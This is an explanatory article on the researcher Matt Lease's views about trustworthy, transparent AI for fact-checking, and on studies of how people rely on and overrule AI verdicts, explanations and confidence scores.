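# Matt Lease on trustworthy AI, transparency and how far people should rely on it

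## Who Matt Lease is and where he has stated his views

Matthew (Matt) Lease is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who studies how people and artificial intelligence (AI) can work together to find and judge information. He builds software that helps people check factual claims, and he speaks to students, the public and Texas legislators about what makes AI worth trusting. He mainly argues that AI should assist human judgment, and that people can sensibly rely on an AI system only when they can see its evidence, uncertainty and errors.

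### Career and affiliations

Lease earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Washington in 1999 and a doctorate from Brown University in 2010. He made his career at the University of Texas at Austin's School of Information, which lists AI, human-computer interaction, search and crowdsourcing among his fields. His lab builds AI models and studies how well they perform and how they affect their users. He also co-directs CosmicAI, a $20 million institute for AI in astronomy.

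The School of Information had been a separate school since 1948. In February 2026, the university's president announced that it would join the computer science and statistics departments in a new School of Computing, as The Daily Texan reported in *Change is essential* (2026). The new school opened in the autumn, and Information is now one of its three departments.

Lease does much of his public work through Good Systems, a $20 million university programme on responsible AI that he helped found and still helps lead. Its chair, Ken Fleischmann, said in Good Systems' interview *'We Chose the Right Problem'* (2026) that planning began in 2016, the programme started in 2019, and its eight years are nearly over. Fleischmann's rule is to ask people what they need and value before designing anything for them, since they will probably reject a tool that meets their needs in a way that offends their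 values.

Within Good Systems, Lease leads a project on information integrity. UT Austin describes it as a six-year effort by seven faculty members to develop AI that can explain its outputs and help combat disinformation (false information spread on purpose). According to Good Systems' page *Designing Responsible AI Technologies to Protect Information Integrity*, the intended users are journalists, professional fact-checkers and information analysts.

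Lease also has ties to technology companies. He is an Amazon Scholar, an academic who works part-time on Amazon's technical problems while keeping a university post. His university profiles list the position without describing the work. In October 2022, the Austin Forum, a local series of public talks on technology, put him on a panel about misinformation and listed his role as part of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing business, which also sells AI services. Micron Technology, a maker of memory chips, gave $150,000 for his work on misinformation, according to UT iSchool's *Tackling Misinformation through Socially-Responsible AI*. These ties are relevant when he discusses the industry itself, such as its motives for adopting safeguards, but they are not evidence that his views follow a company's interest.

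### How a search researcher came to ask about trust

Research on search, or information retrieval, is about how a system should find and rank documents. Research on crowdsourcing is about how to divide a job into small tasks that many people do online, often labelling the examples from which AI learns. Both fields combine software with human judgment, since readers weigh the documents a search engine finds, and crowdsourcing platforms use people to make judgments where software falls short.

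In 2012 Lease, Hohyon Ryu and Nicholas Woodward built a browser for the "memes" underlying the news, meaning similar phrases that spread from source to source and change along the way. Their software detected related phrases and linked them, so that readers could follow a phrase through the sources that had repeated it and decide for themselves what to make of it.

Readers rely more on software when it checks facts than when it searches, because an automatic checker gives them a verdict instead of a list of results. In his lecture slides *Fact Checking and Information Retrieval*, Lease compares fact-checking methods by quality and scale. Professionals do high-quality work but cannot keep up with the volume of claims. Crowds can check more claims, and automatic systems more still, but the quality of both is in doubt.

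That step led him to the question of trust. In a 2020 position paper, *Designing Assistive AI Technologies to Support Human Judging of Information Reliability*, Lease asks "why anyone would trust a black-box AI model telling them what to believe", given how much of the public already doubts established news organisations and professional fact-checkers. People cannot follow how a black-box model gets from input to output. He also complains that many recent models for automatic fact-checking treat the problem as largely computational and neglect the people who would have to use the result.

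Later work from his group supports part of the complaint. Liu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking*, start from the observation that fact-checking organisations have adopted little of what researchers in natural language processing (NLP, software that handles human language) have proposed for them, because the tools fit their practices, values and needs poorly. Das, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Human-centered NLP Technology for Fact-checking*, review the field and favour tools that speed up human fact-checkers over tools that replace them. Lease co-authored both papers, so they are not an independent test of his view. Poor fit is also different from distrust, since a newsroom may ignore an accurate and transparent tool because nobody there needs it.

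### Trust, reliance and related terms

People don't usually distinguish trust from reliance in everyday speech. Suppose a journalist uses an AI tool that labels a politician's claim as false. *Trust* is the journalist's belief that the tool will perform well. *Reliance* is acting on the label, for example by printing it. *Appropriate reliance* means following the tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* means following it when it is wrong. The journalist can also make the opposite mistake and overrule the tool when it is right.

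*Transparency* is openness about a system's data, evidence, method and uncertainty. The tool might list the articles it used and give a confidence score. *Explainability* is the ability to show people why the system gave a particular output, for instance which two articles tipped the verdict towards "false". A developer could publish a full account of the training data and still be unable to explain any single verdict.

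A *human in the loop* is a person who reviews, corrects or completes the AI's work as part of the system's design. In his slides, Lease separates users, such as fact-checkers or platform moderators, from "behind-the-scenes" workers, who do small online tasks that the software cannot manage. Users may have the authority to overrule the AI, while the workers usually never learn what happened to their answers.

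Trust and reliance often go together, but a study that Lease co-wrote shows that they can diverge, so measuring one doesn't establish the other. Sanjana Gautam, then a research fellow at Austin, worked with Lease, Houjiang Liu and Yujin Choi on *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026). They had 15 researchers, all but one from universities, think aloud while using two commercial tools for the early stages of a research project. Research Rabbit lets a user explore networks of papers that cite one another, and Elicit writes summaries of the literature.

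The participants did not fully trust the tools they used. Gautam reports in UT iSchool's *What Are Best Practices for AI Use in Early-Stage Scientific Research?* (2026) that their most common complaint was overstatement, and that a more confident tone made them more suspicious. Some also saw a tool recommend marginal papers in their own field for no apparent reason, and wondered what it would do in a field they knew less well.

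They kept using the tools but changed how they used them. Many accepted a recommended paper if they knew and respected its author, and were sceptical of it if they did not. They let the AI brainstorm and summarise lists of papers, then read the key papers themselves. How much they relied on the tools depended on the stakes and on what they could check, as well as on their opinion of the tools.

A study of fifteen people can show that distrust and use coexist, but not how often. Gautam prefers the think-aloud method to a survey because it avoids the distortions of hindsight, but people may be more careful when narrating their work to a researcher than when working alone. The participants' workaround also has a weakness, since a famous author's paper may not be relevant and an unknown author may have written the best one. It would give little help to a graduate student who recognises few names.

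People can also trust a tool without relying on it. An editor may be convinced that a tool is accurate and still have a person check every claim, because the newspaper is responsible for any mistakes. Conversely, most people rely on a spam filter every day without having formed any belief about how well it works. So a survey in which people say they distrust AI does not establish that they have stopped following its advice, and a design that makes people trust a system more may simply make them follow its errors more often. Evidence on Lease's 2020 question, which is about trust, therefore does not settle his claim that people should use AI sensibly, which is about reliance.

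### His statements and how closely they record his words

The most dependable sources are those that Lease wrote alone. The earliest is a two-page position paper, *Fact Checking and Information Retrieval* (2018), for a conference on search systems in Bertinoro, Italy. The 2020 paper is longer and also describes a working prototype and what he thinks AI needs for people to adopt it. The two papers share a word-for-word passage about the 2012 meme browser, so they are better evidence that his position stayed steady than that he reached the same conclusion twice.

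His lecture slides have the same title as the 2018 paper and are undated. They cite research from 2021 and give his rank as associate professor. The Austin Forum billed him as a full professor in October 2022, so he probably prepared the slides between those dates. They are his own work, but they consist largely of headings, questions and pictures, with no record of what he said, so the questions are weak evidence of his answers.

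The two position papers certainly predate ChatGPT, and the other texts probably do too. OpenAI released the chatbot in late 2022, and it made generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) familiar to the public. For Lease's views on generative AI, readers have to rely on interviews and testimony, which reach them through other people.

Good Systems published several of these. In March 2023 it listed an interview with him about AI and ChatGPT, "Understanding the Ethical Future of AI". Later that year, in *Looking Forward*, the programme's leaders and partners answered set questions about promising developments in AI and pressing ethical concerns. Two articles on misinformation followed on 18 October 2024, shortly before the US presidential election. Lease's name appears in Good Systems' summary of only one of them, "In the Age of Misinformation, Seeing is Not Believing". That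 summary credits a set of points about emotional content and media literacy jointly to him and his colleague Josephine Lukito, so it doesn't support attributing any one of them to Lease alone.

The Texas Legislature invited Lease to speak on responsible AI four times in 2023 and 2024. On 29 April 2024 he gave a House committee its introduction to the subject. The committee published an account of his testimony in the Texas House of Representatives' *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024), which it submitted 17 days later. This account is the fullest statement of his views on policy, but it is also the most awkward to quote because the committee wrote it.

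The committee explains in a disclaimer how it made that account. Staff extracted the audio from the video of the five-and-a-half-hour hearing, and a machine-learning service turned it into text. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, then summarised the text. Further queries picked out "the most impactful quotes" and the main recommendations. People did much of the research, editing and proofreading. This is a human-in-the-loop design of the sort Lease recommends, and it is fair to ask how far to rely on its output.

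The transcription service may have got some of Lease's words wrong, the model may have joined or trimmed his sentences when picking quotations, and the editors may have tidied the result. Some quotations still look close to speech, such as one about self-driving cars with a tangled double "never" that an editor polishing the prose would have removed.

The paraphrases are less reliable. One passage explains that some AI learns from labelled examples and some finds patterns without them, and then calls this distinction crucial to making AI ethical. That does not follow, and a summariser is more likely to have added it than a computer scientist is to have argued it. The chapter also contains a list of twelve risks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and several examples from grocery chains, all of which appear to come from the committee. The term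 "over-reliance" is in the NIST list, so its appearance in the chapter does not prove that Lease used it that day. Even the eight "Recommendations from Matthew Lease" may be in the model's or the editors' words.

Readers can check the committee's account of Lease's testimony against the video of the hearing it posted, which is the authority for his exact words, and against his own writing. The Texas House of Representatives' official minutes (2024) give only times, attendance and topics. The committee reports that Lease called for AI that people can understand and verify, and the 2020 paper supports this. The committee also reports that he proposed that legislatures could require companies to disclose their training data. That proposal does not appear in the 2020 paper, so it rests on the committee's account.

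The main sources for the years after 2024 are a symposium appearance and research that Lease published with others. He spoke at a symposium on machine learning, responsible AI and robotics in Austin in March 2026, according to UT iSchool's *iNSIGHTS 2026*. UT Austin's news report on the event quotes several of his colleagues but not him, though the organisers put recordings of the sessions on YouTube. The think-aloud study is the best written evidence of his thinking from this period, but it has four authors, and Gautam is the one who has explained it in public. Fleischmann says that several Good Systems members testified on the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which became law in 2025, but does not name them.

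## What an AI system should show the people who use it

### Why accuracy is not enough

Automatic fact-checkers are meant for people who are unsure what to believe online. Lease argued in 2018 that anyone sceptical of online information will probably be just as sceptical of a tool that checks it. A newspaper has a name, a record and an editor who can take complaints, but a black-box fact-checker gives only a verdict, so accuracy alone may not persuade a sceptic.

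In the 2020 paper, Lease asks what difference it makes whether a model is right 85% or 87% of the time "if a user does not understand or trust it". He was comparing neural networks, which were more accurate on many tasks but hard to interpret, with simpler probabilistic models that people could follow. The more accurate model would give 20 more correct verdicts in every thousand, but readers who ignore the tool would not benefit from them.

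However, readers who follow the tool without understanding it still benefit from its greater accuracy. The argument for a model people can understand holds only if the accuracy gap is small, because few people would give up twenty points of accuracy for such a model. Sceptics may also be rarer than Lease assumed, since people who tried his prototype tended to believe it even when it was wrong.

Lease names three criteria he considers critical for AI "to be adopted and useful in practice". The system must show its evidence and how it combined that evidence. It must let users apply their own knowledge, because people judge a claim partly by which sources they already find credible. It must also state its uncertainty, so that users can see that the model is fallible. Adoption and usefulness are different aims, since a design can win users over without helping them judge claims better.

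### How the prototype works

Lease and his colleagues built a fact-checker to meet these criteria. *Believe it or not* (Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues, 2018) describes it in detail. The fact-checker follows the steps that schools and libraries teach for judging information: finding several articles, considering how reliable each is and which side it supports, and then deciding.

The user types in a claim, and the system retrieves articles about it. One model compares each headline with the claim and estimates the article's *stance*, meaning whether it supports the claim, denies it or takes no side. A second model combines the stances into a verdict with a confidence level, such as 80% confident that the claim is true. It gives more weight to sources with better reputations, which it learned from 300 claims and 2,595 articles that journalists had labelled. A source's reputation rose when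 it supported true claims and denied false ones.

The screen shows the verdict above a table of the articles. Each article has one slider for its stance and another for its source's reputation. Users can open an article, see whether the model has misread it and move the slider. The system recalculates the verdict at once.

As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose the claim is that a city will close its main library, and the system finds three articles. The system scores each article +1 if it supports the claim, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it denies the claim, then multiplies that score by the source's reputation.

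| Source | Stance | Reputation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | Denies (−1) | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Local news site | Supports (+1) | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Blog | Supports (+1) | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | | | −0.7 |

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns the total *s* into a probability that the claim is true. A total of zero gives 50%, and −0.7 gives 33%. Two of the three articles support the claim, but the system rates it as probably false because the most reputable source denies it. If the user opens the newspaper article and finds that it only reports a debate about the closure, they can change its stance to neutral, which raises the total to +1.3 and the probability to 79%.

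The real probabilistic model, described in *An Interpretable Joint Graphical Model for Fact-Checking from Crowds* (Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues, 2018), is more complicated. It allows three verdicts (true, false and unknown), with separate source weights for each. It treats the stances as uncertain and also estimates how reliable each human labeller is. The team trained the two models separately for the slider version, which made it simpler and fast enough to respond in real time.

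They also left out clues that would not have made sense to users. For example, the word "journalist" was among the best textual predictors of whether a claim was true, but nobody could say why it should make a claim more believable.

Both models in the slider version were right only about 70% of the time. The team could sometimes work out why they failed. For example, the stance model classed many articles as supporting a claim that the golfer Tiger Woods had failed a drug test, when they actually denied it. Many articles about Woods in its training data had supported an unrelated claim, so the model had apparently learned to treat his name as a sign of support. A user could have caught the mistake by opening the articles, but the screen would not have explained it. The prototype shows users how it combines the articles, but much less about how it classifies each one.

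One weakness of the sliders is that a prejudice changes the result exactly as a correction does. In the library example, a user who simply dislikes the newspaper can set its reputation to zero and get the same 79%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that people could build their own echo chambers this way. They also suggest a better use, in which two people who disagree enter each other's assumptions to find out which evidence divides them. Still, a sceptic may well trust the tool more once its results match his views, which would help adoption without improving his judgment.

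### Disclosing training data

In his 2024 testimony, Lease extended the case for openness to the data behind AI models in general. According to the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies' *Interim Report* (2024), he proposed requiring disclosure because users could then make informed decisions about relying on the outputs and because it could help ensure that the data is reliable and ethically gathered.

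The European Union's AI Act now requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. Providers must list the websites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

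The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

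The European duty serves the second of the committee's reasons better than the first. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the summary as helping parties with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders. A newspaper can check whether its own website is on the list. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a politician's claim is true learns very little from the list, because it doesn't show which sources an answer draws on. The model may have been trained on an accurate report and still garble it, or its training data may not have covered the subject. At best, a summary might give users reason not to rely on a model for a whole class of questions, for instance if it showed that the model was trained on almost nothing in their language.

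Lease's prototype was more useful here because it disclosed the training data relevant to each answer. Each source's name linked to a page that listed all its articles in the training data, the claims they covered and the journalists' labels. A user who wondered why a website had a low reputation could see which false claims it had supported. This was practical with 2,595 articles, but a modern language model has far too much training data for anyone to read through. For a chatbot, the nearest substitute is to show the documents behind a particular answer.

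### Whether explanations improve judgment

*The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior*, a 2022 poster by researchers at Good Systems, suggests that transparent AI may prevent "over-trusting" by revealing the reasons for a prediction. If so, explanations should raise trust when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong. Many studies measure only whether trust goes up.

In an early test by Lease's group, Nguyen and colleagues gave their fact-checker to 23 graduate students and showed some of them an explanation with the verdict. Those students reported more satisfaction (p = 0.058) and more trust (p = 0.138), but neither difference reached the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The survey did not measure whether the explanations helped them judge claims correctly.

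In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) found 1,305 studies from 2017 to 2024 and pooled the results of the 90 that met their statistical requirements. Most of these studies concerned AI that does not generate text or images. The correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2, though results varied considerably between studies. Atf and Lewis call this correlation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in the body of the paper. "Weak" is more accurate, since it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

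Even a strong correlation would not have shown that explanations make people better at spotting errors. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, who say that interpretable models could also cause distrust, because they "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". If so, a good explanation of a bad answer should lower trust, and the weak correlation does not count against Lease's position.

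Two experiments from 2026 tested judgment more directly. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims each, along with AI verdicts that were wrong half the time. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had used to reach its verdict.

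Participants could often tell when the verdict was wrong, but they still used it 36% of the time in those cases, compared with 73% when it was right. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how much they relied on the AI or trusted it. They reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources 10–28% of the time.

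These results support showing people evidence, as Lease recommends, and putting it on the same page so they can read it there. They don't show how much the evidence helped, because Warren and colleagues had no comparison group without it. Unlike Lease's prototype, which names its sources, the study withheld source names to avoid bias. Participants complained, and some took statistics as a sign of credibility instead.

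The experiment also shows a risk in his third criterion, stated uncertainty. Participants used 63% of the verdicts given with high certainty and 47% of those given with low certainty, even though Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that confident verdicts were no more likely to be right. People pay attention to confidence scores, so a badly calibrated one will mislead them.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had no evidence to consult. They recruited high-school graduates to judge AI answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve, and half the answers were wrong. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions and paid a bonus for every correct judgment.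 Some participants saw a *reasoning trace*, the text that a model produces on the way to its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
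| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures do not support the word "only". People who saw the full reasoning trace judged just as accurately overall, and they accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation. "False trust", which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group without explanations, at 47%, compared with 41% for those who saw both sides.

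The two-sided arguments are promising because people who saw them accepted the fewest errors. But with groups this small, the drop from 54% to 47% could easily be chance.

Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged only 56% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. An unconvincing trace was a useful warning, since most of the answers with one were wrong. Developers who polish traces to satisfy users might remove that warning.

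### Interpretable models and fluent explanations

In Lease's prototype, the calculation is the explanation of the verdict. If a user changes a stance, the verdict changes by a known rule. A language model's explanation is also generated text, which may not describe how the model reached its answer.

In one part of their experiment, Palod and colleagues used one model to answer the problems and another to write arguments for the answers afterwards. The second model had no access to how the first had worked. Participants still said in 83% of cases that these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the first model's own reasoning traces.

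This strengthens Lease's reason for preferring interpretable models. In 2020 he worried that people would reject an AI system that could not provide explanations. Language models readily generate explanations of their output, and the greater danger is that people will believe explanations that are plausible but false.

However, choosing an interpretable model now means giving up more than the two percentage points in his example. A simple model that compares headlines with a claim cannot answer open questions or follow an argument through a long article, and people now expect AI to do both. Few would go back to such a model just for transparency.

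A designer could combine the two approaches by using a language model to read the articles and estimate their stances, which the prototype's headline model did badly, and a simple sum to produce the verdict. Users would not see why the language model assigned a particular stance, but they could open the article and correct the stance, as in the prototype. They could still trace the verdict to evidence and check it, which is the part of Lease's design that matters most for judgment. This combination suits news claims, which usually rest on reports that readers can inspect. It would have done little for the participants working on physics problems, who had no articles to open.

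## Overreliance and the role of people in the loop

### The 2018 experiments

Lease's prototype can improve people's judgment only if they use what it shows them to catch its mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in 2018 with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants in three experiments judged the same five news claims. Three were false, including the one about Tiger Woods and the drug test, and two were true, including a report that a five-year-old was invoiced for missing a birthday party.

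The first experiment had 113 participants. Everyone saw a screenshot that listed articles about each claim, with headlines and sources. For 55 participants, the screenshot also showed the system's estimates of each article's stance and each source's reputation. Participants rated the claim on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", then saw the system's verdict and could change their rating.

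The system misread the stance of 80% of the articles on one false claim and 90% on another, but made no mistakes on the two true claims. People's errors roughly followed the system's. Their judgments were worse when they saw more wrong estimates (p = 0.014) and better when they saw more correct ones (p = 0.064). Those who had seen only headlines and sources changed their answers more when the verdict appeared, which helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

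Nguyen and colleagues measured reliance, though they call it trust. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so some workers may have copied the system's answers to finish sooner, though the researchers thought only a small minority did.

The result is awkward for Lease's case for transparency. The stance estimates make the prototype more transparent by showing how it reaches its verdict, but they are also the model's guesses, so showing them exposed people to more of its errors. Having the headlines alongside did not prevent the harm. However, participants could not open articles from a screenshot, so this experiment did not test the kind of checking the prototype was built for.

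In the second experiment, 109 people used the working interface, and 58 of them could correct the system with its sliders. The researchers told everyone that the model was only 70% accurate. Participants won or lost up to 20 points on each claim, depending on their stated confidence. Those with sliders scored 1.7 points more per claim on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.166). They did better on the three claims where the system was less accurate, but some of them did worse on the two it got right.

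People who moved the sliders scored no better than people who had sliders and left them alone. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that working with the sliders on the first claim taught the whole group to question the model. That is possible, but everyone learned the right answer after each claim, so people without sliders could also discover that the model made mistakes. In a third experiment, with 106 people, the points game itself made no difference.

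In his 2018 position paper, Lease reported more confidently that users who could interact with wrong predictions "were able to do so and improve their own performance". The experiments provide stronger evidence that people followed the system's errors than that sliders helped them avoid those errors. They therefore support his view that people need help noticing when AI is wrong, but don't establish that his design provides that help.

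### When overruling the AI helps

Suppose an AI system labels 100 claims true or false and gets 80 right. Three people use it. One always follows it, one overrules it mostly when it is wrong, and one overrules it on 20 claims picked at random.

| | Right verdicts overruled (of 80) | Wrong verdicts overruled (of 20) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrules well | 4 | 12 | 88 |
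| Overrules at random | 16 | 4 | 68 |

The final score is 80, plus the number of AI errors caught, minus the number of correct verdicts overturned. Overruling the AI therefore raises the score only if the AI was wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. Scepticism alone is not enough, since the person who overrules at random is the most sceptical of the three and gets the worst score.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that researchers often measure reliance on good and bad advice separately. Measuring only reliance on bad advice can be misleading. The random overruler accepts 16 wrong verdicts and the constant follower accepts 20, so the random overruler looks less overreliant even though it scores 12 points lower.

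The value of a reviewer also depends on how good the AI is. The person who overrules well catches 60% of its errors and overturns 5% of its right verdicts. If the AI improves to 95 right verdicts out of 100, the same person catches three errors but overturns about five right verdicts, which lowers the score to about 93. Above roughly 92% accuracy, this reviewer makes the results worse, even though their skill hasn't changed. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so a reviewer might still be worth having if the few errors caught were the dangerous ones.

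### AI as assistance

According to a Texas House of Representatives committee, Lease's 2024 testimony presented AI's autonomy as a spectrum with three kinds of output. *Predictions*, such as a weather forecast, leave people to decide what to do with them. *Recommendations*, such as suggested films, influence people's choices. *Decisions* take effect without anyone choosing, as when a spam filter removes an email or a self-driving car brakes. The committee also lists human oversight among his recommendations, so that AI does not operate entirely on its own, "particularly in critical decision-making processes".

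The spectrum is useful because it focuses on who acts, but the same model can sit anywhere on it. A fact-checking model's output of "80% likely to be false" is a prediction when a journalist reads it and a decision when a social media platform uses it to delete posts automatically. A recommendation that people always accept works much like a decision, even if a person formally approves it.

Lease has also argued, in lecture slides under the heading "The Myth of Automation", that technological advances since the industrial revolution have not reduced the need for human labour to deliver the "last mile" of what a practical system requires. Automation keeps taking over more tasks, but some work always remains beyond it. He cites research on "ghost work" and "invisible work", terms for the labour behind apparently automatic services.

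This is plausible for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't justify keeping a person in any particular job. Lease's own testimony includes a counterexample, the early twentieth-century "computers" who did calculations by hand until mechanical calculators replaced them. People found other work, but nobody now checks a calculator's sums.

In the slides, Lease then asks whether the human in the loop is the user or a behind-the-scenes worker. The answer matters for the oversight he wants, because a company could truthfully say that people review its AI's output even if those people are crowd workers with a few seconds per item and no power to change the system. A rule that requires a human in the loop would need to specify what that person can see and overrule.

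Professional fact-checkers are users with real authority, and Liu and colleagues asked 22 of them, from nine countries, what help they wanted. All 22 described how they work, and 20 then sketched possible tools with a designer and an AI researcher, producing 11 ideas. The fact-checkers wanted AI to forecast false claims before events such as elections, monitor sources that repeatedly spread them, and help choose which claims to check. They also wanted help preparing the short briefs they use to pitch stories to editors, finding official statistics, and drafting and editing reports. Some asked for references they could check and for the AI's error rate.

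None of the 11 ideas was for a tool that would deliver the final verdict, although an AI-written brief might include a provisional one. This fits Lease's view of AI as assistance. But it is evidence only of what fact-checkers want, and people may prefer tools that leave the central part of their job to them. The researchers did not build the tools or test whether they improved the work.

### When human review improves a decision

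Lease's remark about self-driving cars is in tension with his call for human oversight. He told the committee that such cars will always have some crashes, and that the question is "when it would have fewer crashes than people do right now today". By that standard, a car that is safer than human drivers should drive whether or not anyone supervises it, even though few decisions are more critical than those a car makes at speed.

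He could reconcile the two by separating oversight of a system from review of each decision. Nobody can usefully approve every turn of the wheel, but regulators can provide human oversight without a human in the loop by comparing crash rates, investigating accidents and taking a faulty model off the road. The recommendation in the committee's account goes further and calls specifically for human-in-the-loop systems.

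If outcomes decide the question for cars, they should count for fact-checking too, where adding a person has had mixed results. The researcher Alex Moehring gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists, with disappointing results, according to *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025). *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Ortmann Lee, 2026) describes an experiment on the Duolingo English Test, a language exam, in which human review amplified the AI's false signals. *AI has a huge trust problem* (Brisbin, 2024) reports the opposite failure in hiring research at Lease's university, where people who override an AI's recommendations can overcorrect for bias.

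Human review is most likely to help when the reviewer knows something the AI does not and has time to use it. A journalist who can phone the politician quoted in a claim meets both conditions. A passenger with one second to grab the wheel lacks the time, and a crowd worker who sees a post without its context may lack the knowledge. Lease's lab also seems to treat human involvement as a practical remedy for AI's weaknesses rather than a permanent requirement. According to *Matthew Lease*, his University of Texas at Austin biography page, the lab designs human-in-the-loop approaches "when automated AI falls short".

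Another reason to keep people involved is that someone needs to explain disputed judgments and answer for them, however accurate the software is. Anyone can count crashes, but people often disagree about whether a fact-check is wrong. One of the five claims in the 2018 study was that the police officer leading the investigation into the attack on *Charlie Hebdo*, a French magazine, had killed himself. None of the articles denied it, but the journalists who labelled the claims marked it false because they considered the report exaggerated. One participant complained that they had followed the links and were certain a claim marked false was true. Someone also needs to explain and answer for parole decisions, even if software predicts reoffending better than a judge does.

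### Whether people check when they can

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether people check a chatbot's answers when they can also search the web. The 199 participants answered six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and three of the six were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, click a button for a Google search or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

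People still relied on wrong answers, and checking was mostly a personal habit. Eighty-two people opened web pages other than AI tools on every question, and 63 never did. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether they checked. People with more trust in chatbots opened fewer outside sources. They did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, much like the constant follower in the example above. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so the experience may have influenced it.

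Opening more web pages did not predict better answers. This may be because Yazan and colleagues deliberately used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so people who searched would often have found the same mistake. Consulting other AI tools did predict higher accuracy overall, but the benefit was clear only when the chatbot was right, not when people needed to reject a wrong answer.

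The experiment had no group without web access, so it can't show how much searching reduced reliance, only that searching did not eliminate it. A chatbot that is wrong half the time is also unusual. The researchers had planned to use questions that earlier models had answered incorrectly, but newer models could answer most of them. Someone who rarely checks may be behaving sensibly with a chatbot that is nearly always right, but will be misled when it is wrong.

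The difficulty for Lease is that 63 people could have checked answers against ordinary web pages but never did. Putting the evidence beside the answer probably helps, since most participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment opened documents on the same page. A friendlier tone may hurt. Half of Yazan and colleagues' participants had a chatbot that used emojis and warm language, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than those with a neutral one (p = 0.030).

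### What happens to unaided judgment

Even good advice may have a drawback if people stop practising the skill it replaces. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

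People's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points with the chatbot's help. They then judged new items alone, and their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0 (p < 0.001). Almost all of the decline was in spotting fake items. By the end, 18 of the 67 people had come to believe that the AI was teaching them to tell real news from fake.

The 15-point fall is measured from how people did immediately after their first session with the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline from before the study started. Their judgments at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, and these fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance (p = 0.127). There was also no comparison group doing the same tasks without AI, so boredom or tiredness may explain some of the 15-point fall. The study gives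 good evidence that people did not learn to spot fake news, but much weaker evidence that they lost an ability they had.

The study also did not measure overreliance in the strict sense. Rani and colleagues had already removed the six items that their AI misclassified, so following it on the remaining 49 was the right choice. The possible harm is dependence, which Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish from overreliance and link to a loss of skill. Dependence may not matter much while the AI is available and right, but when the AI is wrong, people need some independent ability to notice. A reviewer who loses that ability is still in the loop but catches fewer errors.

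Lease can reasonably reply that this chatbot worked very differently from his design. The researchers instructed it to persuade people of the right answer, whereas his prototype leaves people to weigh the articles themselves. Nguyen and colleagues hoped that using the prototype would also teach people how to assess a claim. Valdemar Danry, who co-led the MIT study, draws a similar distinction in MIT News. He says AI that "tells" encourages reliance, while AI that "asks" is better at engaging people to learn.

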